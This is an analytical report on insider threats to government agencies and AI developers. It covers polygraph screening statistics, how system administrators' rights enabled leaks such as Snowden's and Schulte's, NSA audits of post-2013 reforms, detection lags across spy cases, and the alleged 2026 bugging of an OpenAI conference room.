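Ames and Hanssen were different, because they turned to spying after they were hired. Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985, and no investigator in the 1960s could have discovered that he would do so. In the cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, people also usually turned to spying after they were hired.

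Continuous vetting is meant to catch people who change after they are hired, and it might have helped with Ames. Automatic checks of the Treasury's reports on his cash deposits could have raised an alert years before CIA investigators saw them, though somebody would still have had to doubt his story about his wife's money. Montes took no large payments, and Snowden's objections to surveillance would not have appeared in a bank or police record. Teixeira's supervisors knew what he was doing at work but filed no reports that an automatic check could have found.

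### What a polygraph measures

Fear of being caught in a lie can change the bodily responses that a polygraph records, but so can anxiety about the test itself. An examiner therefore has to infer deception from signs that honest people also show.

A polygraph works best when the question is about a particular event. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. Screening questions are vaguer because they aren't prompted by a specific incident. A person who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised may not know whether a careless remark to a colleague counts.

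The most thorough review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined the use of polygraphs to screen employees, notably at the Department of Energy's laboratories. A committee of scientists estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies, many of poor quality, all of which involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. The committee concluded that polygraphs can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat them. Accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. Laboratory studies also suggested that some people can fool an examiner by deliberately altering their responses, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to teach its spies to do this.

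### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supports, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can choose how suspicious a response must be before a person fails. A stricter setting catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

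| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the strict setting, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them, about one in 200, are spies. An agency would have to investigate all 1,606 to find the 8. If it acted on the results alone, it would wreck the careers of nearly 1,600 loyal employees.

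The lenient setting spares almost all the innocent people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing is weak evidence of innocence, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. The test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but declaring everybody innocent would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to any screening for rare offenders, including software that flags odd behaviour on a network. When almost everybody is innocent, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are offenders. If a test catches 8 of the 10 spies, someone who fails it is probably a spy only if fewer than 8 of the 9,990 innocent people also fail.

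Real spies are probably much rarer than in the example. At one in 1,000, more than 2,000 of the people with access to the defence department's secrets would be spies. Jaros and colleagues had only 83 convicted people to study from about three decades. Many other spies must have escaped detection, but there would have to be a great many of them to reach that rate.

Doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, whereas agencies can follow a failed polygraph only with a long investigation. The National Research Council therefore advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to look further. American rules now partly follow this advice, since officials cannot refuse a clearance on a polygraph result alone, according to ClearanceJobs. Congress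 told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of the Council's review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and abolishing the department's polygraph screening as options.

A test becomes more useful when investigators already have a short list of suspects. The joint mole hunt of 1991 began with 198 names. If one of them was the mole, about 32 innocent people would have failed a test as accurate as the one in the example on its strict setting, few enough for investigators to check their bank accounts. The test would also have had a one-in-five chance of missing the mole, and Ames did pass his polygraph that year.

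### What the case studies leave out

The failures in the table show that vetting misses people, but they make it look worse than it is because they include only people whom officials let in. An applicant rejected for lying about debts never had the chance to steal anything, and others with something to hide may never have applied. Nobody knows how many of these people would have become spies or leakers, and an agency could find out only by hiring them.

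Some of the benefit comes from what people believe about the checks. An applicant who thinks the polygraph will expose a lie may confess even if it could not have detected the lie. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some violations and leads some people to admit violations they have committed. It based this view on field reports and indirect research rather than a direct test.

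That kind of deterrence is fragile, because it is strongest when people overestimate the polygraph, and managers who overestimate it may relax other precautions. The CIA put its inquiry into Ames on hold a few months after he passed his second test. The public record does not show that the test was the reason, but passing it could only have made him look less suspicious. The polygraph evidently did not deter him, since he spied for nearly nine years in an agency that used it.

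Hanssen's remark about financial disclosure and Montes's about bag searches suggest that checking for a specific act can be more effective than asking a general question about loyalty, though both remarks are only the spies' own accounts.

A clearance also gives the government legal power over the person who holds it. Cleared staff consent to searches of their records and have to report certain foreign contacts and travel. Lying to investigators is itself a crime. An agency can take away someone's access on doubts alone, long before prosecutors have a case, but this means it can also suspend an innocent person, as the CIA did with Brian Kelley.

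### Should AI developers' staff need clearances?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that leading AI laboratories need security clearances and far stricter vetting to keep their work from China. The argument is that model weights could be as valuable to a foreign state as many classified documents, yet the people who handle them may have had only a commercial background check.

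A developer could not introduce clearances by itself. It would need a government sponsor, and its employees would need either a reason to see classified information or a post that the government considers sensitive. *SEAD 4*, the directive that sets the 13 guidelines, covers contractors, licensees and government grant holders as well as officials, but only if they need to be eligible for such access or such a post. A private company's model weights are not normally classified. To clear everyone who works with them, the government would have to classify the weights, designate the jobs as sensitive or pass a new law.

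Citizenship is a harder problem because only American citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. Agencies can grant non-citizens limited access to particular classified material, but they rarely do. Many researchers at American AI companies came from abroad, and a company that required clearances would have to dismiss those who are not citizens or keep them away from its most important work. Some would probably join a competitor, perhaps in another country. American law also generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

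A citizens-only rule would have stopped some thefts, such as the copying of Google's documents by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national. But everyone in the table above was an American citizen, which shows that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty. The table is weak evidence for comparing citizens with non-citizens, because non-citizens can seldom hold clearances and so had little chance of appearing in it.

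An authoritarian government can put pressure on an employee by threatening relatives who live there. Adjudicators already consider this risk under the heading of foreign influence. But as with polygraph screening, excluding people on this basis would affect many innocent people for each guilty one. If a company has 1,000 employees with close family in China and one of them is a thief, excluding them all removes 999 innocent people. The company could instead limit what any one employee can copy, regardless of nationality.

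The delay would also hurt companies, because eight months is a long time to wait for a new researcher, and candidates with foreign ties might well wait longer. A few thousand AI engineers would, however, add little to the work of DCSA, which already has about 984,000 contractor staff in continuous vetting.

A clearance at hiring would also have revealed little about an engineer like Ding, who first exchanged messages with the recruiter in China the year after he joined Google. The duties that come with a clearance, such as reporting foreign travel and outside work, might have helped more. Someone with those duties cannot secretly run a company in China without breaking the rules, which is reason enough to take away their access. An employer can put similar duties in a contract and apply them to everyone, but it cannot search government records or prosecute someone for lying.

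A narrower scheme would make more sense than clearing whole companies. The government already vets people in "public trust" positions, whose misconduct could damage confidence in the government without threatening national security. A similar check could cover the few staff who can copy weights, and a new law could open it to non-citizens. The government would need to run it better than it runs the existing programme. Continuous vetting was supposed to cover all public trust staff by September 2025, but by mid-2026 it covered 54 per cent.

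Giving clearances to a few security managers at each developer would be easier, and would let the government give them classified warnings about spies. Twitter and Trenchant both depended on outside warnings. Peter Williams, the manager who oversaw Trenchant's inquiry, was the thief, so a company would still need more than one person to receive such a warning.

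## Why are system administrators hard to guard against?

System administrators run computer systems, so they can do things that ordinary users cannot, such as read other people's files or change system settings. Vetting cannot reliably identify the few who will misuse this access, so organisations also try to limit what any one administrator can do. This is difficult because administrators often install and maintain the controls meant to restrict them.

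### What administrator rights allow

On most office networks, each file has a list of people who may open it. Administrators maintain these lists and can usually add themselves to a list or bypass it. They need this power to recover files whose owners have left, but they don't need to read them. Edward Snowden used his administrator rights at the NSA to search his co-workers' network drives.

Administrators can also act through other people's accounts. They can reset a colleague's password and sign in as that person, so the log shows the colleague's name.

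Administrators may also be able to reach sensitive data through backups. An organisation regularly copies its data to recover from failures, and the copies bring together files that many separate permissions protect on the live system. Few people work with the backups day to day, so an intruder there may go unnoticed. Joshua Schulte took the CIA's hacking tools from backups.

Copying a great deal of data may also look like part of an administrator's job, as it did in Snowden's case. An analyst who copied as much would have had a harder time explaining why.

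Finally, administrators often control the logs. They may decide what a system records, how long it keeps the records and who can read them. Schulte deleted hundreds of log files after copying the archives. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, could see all the logs on Trenchant's secure network while the company was looking for the leak.

Organisations cannot simply withdraw these rights, because systems break and somebody has to fix them quickly. According to the House Intelligence Committee, in June 2012 Snowden, then a contractor, installed a routine update meant to close a security hole in servers supporting the NSA's field sites. The servers crashed, and several sites lost access to the network. Whoever repaired the servers would have needed rights similar to his.

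### Which insiders relied on these rights?

Schulte relied on administrator privileges the most, both to take the archives and to hide the theft. Users of the CIA's development network shared administrator passwords, so some of his colleagues could perhaps have done the same.

Administrator rights were also central for Snowden at first, but he took many of the documents later, as an analyst.

It is less clear how much special access rights mattered in Jack Teixeira's case. He had a Top Secret account because of his maintenance job, but he apparently used it as any other reader would. It is also unclear from the public record whether Williams needed his special rights to copy Trenchant's code.

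Chelsea Manning, Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Google's Linwei Ding could already read the material as part of their jobs, and none of them used administrator rights.

After Snowden's leak, the Washington Times (2013) reported that more than 1,000 NSA technicians, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access as he had. But the cases give only limited support to the idea that administrators are the main danger. Most of these insiders used ordinary access, and the amount they took is a poor guide to the harm they did. Ames, for example, did serious harm with a few pounds of paper.

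Administrators may still be riskier than other employees, even if they are a minority of thieves, because there are so few of them. If one employee in 50 were an administrator, but one thief in six were, an administrator would be about eight times as likely to steal as the average employee. Nobody can work out the real ratio from a dozen famous cases, some of which are famous because the thief had wide access and took a great deal.

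There is better evidence for the narrower claim that administrators can take more at once than most employees and can destroy the traces afterwards. This is true of anyone with the same powers, whatever their job title. The CIA overlooked this when it reviewed "privileged users" (people with special rights) on its office network but not developers such as Schulte.

### How the controls work and how they fail

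The simplest control is to have fewer administrators, since each one is a possible thief and a possible target for a foreign intelligence service. Software can take over routine jobs such as installing updates, but whoever controls that software may be able to change thousands of machines at once. Having fewer administrators also leaves fewer colleagues to notice something odd, as another administrator did when Snowden's network drive filled up.

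Organisations can also grant rights for a limited time. An administrator works from an ordinary account, asks for extra rights to carry out a particular repair, and loses them when the time is up. A thief then has only a short time to act, and a reviewer can compare each request with the work done. The method fails if the system blocks new sign-ins but leaves existing sessions open, a weakness Schulte exploited when the CIA removed his rights. Old permissions can also remain after a policy changes, as may have happened with Ali Alzabarah's access to user data at Twitter.

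Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that nobody controls all of it. One team might run the servers, while other teams keep the backups, grant access rights and review the logs. A thief would then need an accomplice. Small offices may not have enough staff for this, and shared passwords defeat it, because a member of one team can sign in as a member of another. It can also fail at senior levels, as it did when Trenchant let Williams oversee its leak inquiry.

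A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action or take part in it. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* described a version the NSA was considering in June 2013. Two people with comparable authority and experience would have to be present before anyone could reach highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. They need to be comparable because a novice watching an expert type commands cannot tell a backup from a theft, and a junior employee may not dare to object.

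Habit is the main weakness of the two-person rule. Someone who approves dozens of legitimate requests a week will probably stop reading them, especially if refusing one means an argument with a colleague. If approval requires only a password, one person can also make a request and approve it with a colleague's credentials. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden had obtained such credentials.

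To protect logs, an organisation can immediately send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new records but does not let administrators of the original system change or delete old ones. If the CIA had done this, Schulte could have deleted the local files but not the copies, and the deletion would have been suspicious. An administrator may still be able to switch off logging before misusing the system, so somebody has to notice when the records stop arriving. The records are also of little use if nobody reads them, and the FBI failed to review Robert Hanssen's searches.

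Encryption can let administrators store and back up files without being able to read them, as long as somebody else holds the key. This protects a stolen backup unless the key was stored on the same server. Encryption is much less effective while people are using the data, because a computer normally has to decrypt a file to work with it, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the readable version. The same is true of model weights while a model is running. The people who manage the keys also become powerful insiders, so they need controls of their own.

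### What the NSA promised in 2013

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, admitted that no red flags went up when Snowden took the documents. Rappler reported in June 2013 that the agency was introducing a two-person rule and a way to track what its administrators did and took. An article reposted by LinuxSecurity quoted Alexander as saying that the rule was in place but would take time to reach the whole agency because some 15,000 sites needed work.

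In August, Alexander said the NSA was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 per cent, though "not fast enough", according to The Fiscal Times. The agency planned to make the cut over several years as it moved to a cloud system that would transfer and store data automatically. His reason, quoted in The Washington Times, was that people had been doing "what machines are probably better at doing".

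The NSA's two promises, to cut the number of administrators and to have them work in pairs, were hard to combine. A thousand administrators working alone can do a thousand jobs at once, but a hundred working in pairs can do only fifty. The NSA would have had to automate almost all the rest or limit the two-person rule to a small number of tasks.

### What auditors found in 2016

These reforms were part of a campaign called Secure the Net, which eventually had 40 measures. The director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The auditors chose seven measures concerning people with privileged access, which they considered especially important, and visited four sites. In August 2016 they reported their findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged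 Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, which was secret until 2017.

| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Introduce a new model of administration with tiers of access | Carried out |
| Count the administrators and remove rights from people who did not need them | Carried out |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out |
| Add a second stage when administrators prove their identity | Partly carried out |
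| Use technology to monitor privileged users | Not carried out effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not carried out effectively |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not carried out effectively |

The two-person measure in the audit applied to entering server rooms, so it was narrower than the rule Alexander had described for accessing or moving data. Even this narrower measure was incomplete. At sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms, and the NSA had no guidance on managing keys.

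The NSA did not initially know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of people allowed to use removable media, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak.

Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed some users' privileged access and made them reapply with a justification. This is a good way to find out who needs such access, but the agency did not do it for everyone. It then reported a reduction in the number of privileged users by comparing the result with an earlier figure it could not support. That number rose steadily from then on, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

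Much the same happened with removable media devices. In early 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted permission to use them apply for it. The agency received fewer requests than the number of people it estimated already had permission, so it counted the measure as complete, although officials admitted that the estimate was unsubstantiated. The number of approved people grew over the next 12 months.

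Censors removed the figures from the published audit, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA came close to the 90 per cent cut. The number of administrators may have fallen while the number of other privileged users rose. Even so, a rising total is hard to reconcile with Alexander's aim of reducing the number of people with access to secrets.

The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. An NSA technology official told them that the agency had put action ahead of assessing particular risks, and it did not assess those risks until April 2016. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious leak, that its progress was "a good news story", and that no measure could remove the danger completely. The auditors accepted the last point. Urgency is a fair defence of the rushed work in the summer of 2013, but a weak one for monitoring that was still incomplete three years later.

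The CIA had similar gaps. The House Intelligence Committee cited a recent finding by the CIA's inspector general that the agency had not introduced multi-factor authentication, such as a physical token, for privileged users of either its office network or its mission systems. Without a second factor, a stolen or shared password can be enough to log in as one of those users.

### Later audits

Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms that still lacked proper two-person controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) listed the same failure for the six months to March 2022, and the office repeated it in identical words in September. The repetition may mean that old recommendations remained open, not that inspectors kept finding new breaches, but either way the NSA had not fully solved the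 problem nine years after Alexander announced the two-person rule.

In 2022, inspectors also found smaller lapses at an NSA office serving two military commands. Equipment racks were unsecured, and some of the commands' staff were unofficially managing the equipment space. A list of approved administrators would not have included these staff. The inspector general was still testing the NSA's claim that it had improved its controls on removable media.

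The NSA had made some progress by 2022, when the inspector general judged that it was consistently applying its policies on identity and access. That earned it the third of five levels on a government scale. A security programme has to reach the fourth level to count as effective.

An outside accounting firm found that the NSA's programme as a whole was still below that level on 31 May 2025, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The firm made 13 findings and attributed them to managers who did not consistently apply and enforce security policies. It reviewed the agency's information security in general, so its findings are only indirect evidence about administrators.

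## How long does detection take, and what brings it about?

An organisation can notice a loss years before it knows who caused it, or learn both within a week, so two intervals are worth measuring. Both start with the first theft or act of spying. The first ends when the organisation learns that it has lost something, and the second, called the detection lag, ends when it identifies the person responsible.

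Aldrich Ames began spying in April 1985, and by that autumn the CIA knew that its Soviet operations were failing. It took about seven more years to settle on him. In the Vault 7 case, the CIA did not know for almost a year that its hacking tools had been stolen in 2016, but Joshua Schulte became a suspect within weeks of WikiLeaks' announcement. The CIA needed a better way to identify the culprit in the first case and to detect the theft in the second.

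How long detection takes also affects whether people spy. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Robert Hanssen said after his arrest that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

### Twelve cases compared

Many of the dates below are approximate. Ali Alzabarah has never stood trial, so his row rests on allegations.

| Person | First act | Loss noticed | Person identified | Detection lag | What exposed the person |
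|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | May 2017 | About 1 June 2017 | By 3 June 2017 | Under a month | A news outlet showed the government the document |
| Zhang (Apple) | April 2018 | Spring 2018 | Spring 2018 | Weeks | His manager's suspicion |
| Manning | December 2009 | February 2010 at the earliest | May 2010 | 5 months | An online acquaintance |
| Alzabarah (Twitter) | May 2015 | Late 2015 | Late 2015 | 6 months | A warning from Western officials |
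| Snowden | July 2012 | June 2013 | June 2013 | 11 months | Publication |
| Schulte | April 2016 | March 2017 | March 2017 | 11 months | Publication |
| Teixeira | February 2022 | April 2023 | April 2023 | 14 months | Publication |
| Ding (Google) | May 2022 | December 2023 | December 2023 | 19 months | An outsider's tip about his presentation |
| Williams (Trenchant) | April 2022 | October 2024 | By August 2025 | Up to 40 months | An FBI investigation |
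| Ames | April 1985 | Autumn 1985 | 1992 or 1993 | About 8 years | A colleague's tip, then bank records |
| Montes | 1985 | By 2000 | 2000 | About 15 years | A security officer who remembered a colleague's report |
| Hanssen | November 1979 | Late 1986 | Late 2000 | 21 years | A paid Russian source |

The median lag is about a year. The average is more than four years, because Ames, Ana Montes and Hanssen lasted so long.

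The median depends heavily on which cases are in the table. Replacing Reality Winner and Xiaolang Zhang with Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, who took NSA material home for roughly 18 years and five years respectively, would raise the median to about two and a half years. Most of the people in the table are well known, partly because they took a great deal or went undetected for a long time. A dozen chosen cases therefore cannot show how long a typical theft goes undetected or which method of detection works best.

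A spy can go undetected for a long time without much skill. Hanssen used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB, and he set up an FBI camera at a place where he exchanged packages with Soviet military intelligence. The inspector general concluded that he lasted so long because of weaknesses in the FBI's security and counterintelligence, not because he was unusually clever.

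When leaked material is published, the government often identifies the leaker soon after it learns of the leak. In the cases of Winner, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, this took only days or weeks. A published document shows investigators exactly what was leaked, so they can check who had access to it. When the recipient keeps the material secret, investigators have much less evidence. After the first losses, it took them about seven years to identify Ames and 14 to identify Hanssen.

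Publication does not always lead to a name, however, as the Shadow Brokers' releases showed.

The organisation's own monitoring did not expose the person in any of the twelve cases. Google's came closest. It flagged some of Linwei Ding's uploads about three weeks before the outsider's tip, but the investigator believed his denials. Monitoring was more useful once somebody had raised the alarm. Print records narrowed the search for Winner to six people, and download records supported the Apple manager's suspicion of Zhang. TSMC says its routine monitoring did catch the engineers whom Taiwan charged in 2025. Such successes may be more common than the table suggests, since a theft that a company stops early is less likely to become famous.

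Colleagues sometimes had useful information that did not lead to detection. While Ames was in Rome, a subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. She searched the office database and concluded that she was right, but did not tell any senior manager, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found.

### From suspicion to arrest

It can be hard to say when an organisation has identified someone. By late 1992 the joint CIA and FBI mole hunters had found Ames's unexplained money, but their final report, in March 1993, presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees who had access to the lost operations. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General criticised the report for not singling him out when the team already had compelling evidence against him.

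A spy can keep taking secrets after investigators identify him, because they still need evidence that will stand up in court, and removing his access may warn him. Even after the mole hunters had firm information about Ames, nobody made a conscious effort to limit what he could read in his new job at the CIA's Counternarcotics Center. In autumn 1993 a change in the agency's computer system gave him access to more classified material. He copied secret cables onto floppy disks, but the FBI arrested him before he could give them to the Russians.

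A long lag also makes it harder to work out what happened. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), which covers the Montes case, reported that some officials struggled to remember events from years earlier and that its investigators could not recover all the old paper records. It recommended that the defence department keep its counterintelligence polygraph charts for at least 35 years.

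### Nathan Laatsch

Like Montes, Nathan Laatsch worked at the DIA. He was an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, and his job involved monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted. In March 2025 he emailed a foreign government and offered it classified information, writing that he did not agree with the Trump administration's values. American officials have described the country only as friendly, but *The Washington Post* identified it as Germany, according to ClearanceJobs.

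The FBI learned of the offer that same month, and one of its agents began writing to Laatsch, posing as a representative of the foreign government. Over about three days in late April, Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the notes out. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in northern Virginia while FBI agents watched. It held typed documents with markings as high as Top Secret. A week later he asked for foreign citizenship in return for more information, because he expected little lasting improvement at home.

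From 15 to 27 May, Laatsch copied more pages and hid them in his clothing to get them out of the building. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he handed over more documents. Belmore (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* that he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. He faces up to life in prison, and the court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

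The FBI detected Laatsch very quickly. It knew about him before he had delivered anything and controlled both deliveries, so no foreign government received the material. But the speed probably had more to do with which government he approached than with the DIA's defences. The FBI started its operation after a tip, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. The tip most likely came from the government he emailed, since few other people would have seen the message. A hostile intelligence service would have had good reason to keep his offer secret and might have run him for years, as Cuba ran Montes.

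Laatsch's method would also have been hard for monitoring software to catch, because copying a document by hand leaves a record of opening it, but not of a download or print job.

### How long have American spies lasted?

The best systematic figures come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), which Katherine Herbig of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman wrote for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Herbig used published sources to compare 209 people. Most had spied for foreign governments, but she also counted leakers such as Manning and Snowden, and people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets. She grouped them by when they began.

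| How long they passed information | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing any | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Laatsch would belong in the first row. Among the 155 people who did pass something on, the median duration was between one and five years. Detection can take longer, because some people stop years before anyone identifies them.

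The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 26 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent after 1990. Herbig called this trend heartening for counterespionage, which may be right, but the counts support a more cautious reading.

The fall in the 1980s came entirely from people who failed to pass anything on. Herbig attributes many of those failures to young enlisted soldiers and sailors who tried to sell secrets. The FBI was stopping more amateurs, but among people who did pass something on, the share who lasted five years or more was about the same, at 40 per cent in the earliest group and 42 per cent in the 1980s.

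After 1990 that share fell to 25 per cent. This looks more like real progress, though part of the fall is due to when the study ended. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from the data. The kinds of cases also changed. Classic espionage for a foreign government made up 95 per cent of the 1980s group but 78 per cent of the latest one, and leakers, who made up some of the rest, tend to be discovered sooner.

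Herbig's cases also include detection by luck. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman in the US Navy, sent a jihadist website in London the plan for his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf in spring 2001. Investigators found the plan on a disk when they raided the home of the website's founder, who was arrested in 2004. Abujihaad was not charged until after December 2006, when the FBI arrested his former roommate over a planned attack on a shopping mall. The roommate recalled that Abujihaad had burst into tears at the news from London and said, "I think this is about me!" Agents arrested Abujihaad in March 2007, about six years after the leak, and he received a ten-year sentence.

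### Figures from companies

Companies seldom publish their insider cases, so the figures for them are weaker. The CERT Division, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected insider cases from American firms and agencies since the early 2000s. In its 2012 study of financial-industry fraud by 67 insiders, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, an average of about 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its detection. Thefts of information could take longer to notice, because copying a file does not leave a gap in somebody's accounts the way stealing money eventually does.

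More recent surveys give much shorter times. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, reported in 2025 that companies took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. DTEX, which sells employee-monitoring software, sponsored the survey. The 81-day average is not comparable with the 32 months because it includes careless mistakes, which people have less reason to hide than theft. It also leaves out thefts that companies have not noticed.

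### The effect of spies whom nobody finds

That last problem affects every figure above, because all of them are based on cases that came to light. Suppose ten people begin spying in the same year. Investigators identify five of them, after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years, so the average recorded lag is 4 years. The other five are still undiscovered after 12 years, so the true average for all ten is at least 8 years.

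This holds even if some of the undiscovered five stopped spying after a month, since the lag continues until somebody identifies them. The size of the error depends on how many people escape detection. If investigators found nine of the ten, again after an average of 4 years, and the tenth was still undiscovered after 12 years, the true average would be at least 4.8 years. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the published figures can't be corrected and are best read as minimums.

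The error is probably smaller for leaks to the press, because publication reveals that a leak has occurred. It is probably largest for careful spies such as Montes.

### Has monitoring shortened the lag since 2013?

There is little sign that the government identified leakers faster after the reforms that followed Snowden's leak. Before the reforms, it took about 5 months to identify Manning and 11 months to identify Snowden. Afterwards, it took less than a month to identify Winner, 11 months to identify Schulte and 14 months to identify Teixeira. These figures are a poor test of whether monitoring speeds up detection, because the CIA did not monitor Schulte's network and nobody monitored the printer Teixeira used. Those gaps do show that the reforms had not reached some of the places where they mattered.

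Henry Frese worked at the DIA, where Laatsch later monitored staff. Several times in 2018 and 2019, he searched classified systems for information that two journalists had requested. The Justice Department says he also sent secrets at least twice to an overseas consultant by direct message on a social media site. Searches for a reporter leave records, but they may look like ordinary research unless a reviewer knows what the employee is supposed to be working on.

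How long it takes to detect a leak depends mostly on how soon the material becomes public. WikiLeaks held the CIA's tools for about ten months, while the outlet that received Winner's document showed it to the government within weeks. In both cases the publisher chose the timing, and better monitoring would have sped up detection only by catching the leaker before publication.

There is stronger evidence that monitoring has shortened the time between learning of a leak and identifying the leaker. The audit that led to Winner took only days and depended on a record of who had printed the report. The evidence is still mixed, because investigators also suspected Schulte quickly, even though the CIA's records were poor.

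It is too early to tell whether agencies are catching spies faster. If an agency hired a spy in 2014 who was as careful as Montes, and took as long to find them, it would make the arrest in about 2030. The known spies who started since 2013 are necessarily the ones investigators found fairly quickly, so detection would appear faster even if it had not improved.

An organisation could test its monitoring by staging thefts. A trusted employee would copy marked files on a known date, and the organisation would record how long its staff take to notice the theft and identify the employee. Unlike court records, the results would include thefts that nobody notices. The test would be less useful for studying long-term spies like Montes, because few organisations would run one for 15 years.

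## What insider cases have AI developers had?

Few insider cases at AI developers have become public, and most did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding copied documents about Google's chips and software. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of recording his employer's meetings, and xAI has accused a researcher of copying its secrets before he left. In the two known leaks of weights, Meta and the French developer Mistral had already given the files to outsiders.

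### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. His LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026). On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

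People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to use the room or join the meetings. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), citing the criminal complaint, reported that the room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October, that camera filmed a man, whom the FBI identified as Alfozan, checking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes this footage as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier.

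The rest of the evidence is also circumstantial, but there is a lot of it. According to the complaint, Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Days before his arrest, he left a bag unattended in another room, and OpenAI staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also allege he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that encrypted its memory card and allowed live listening.

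FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Ding's espionage convictions.

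OpenAI fired Alfozan and said that "at this time" it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement did not cover what people had said in meetings. OpenAI also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those included discussion of possible trade secrets, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Some had AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

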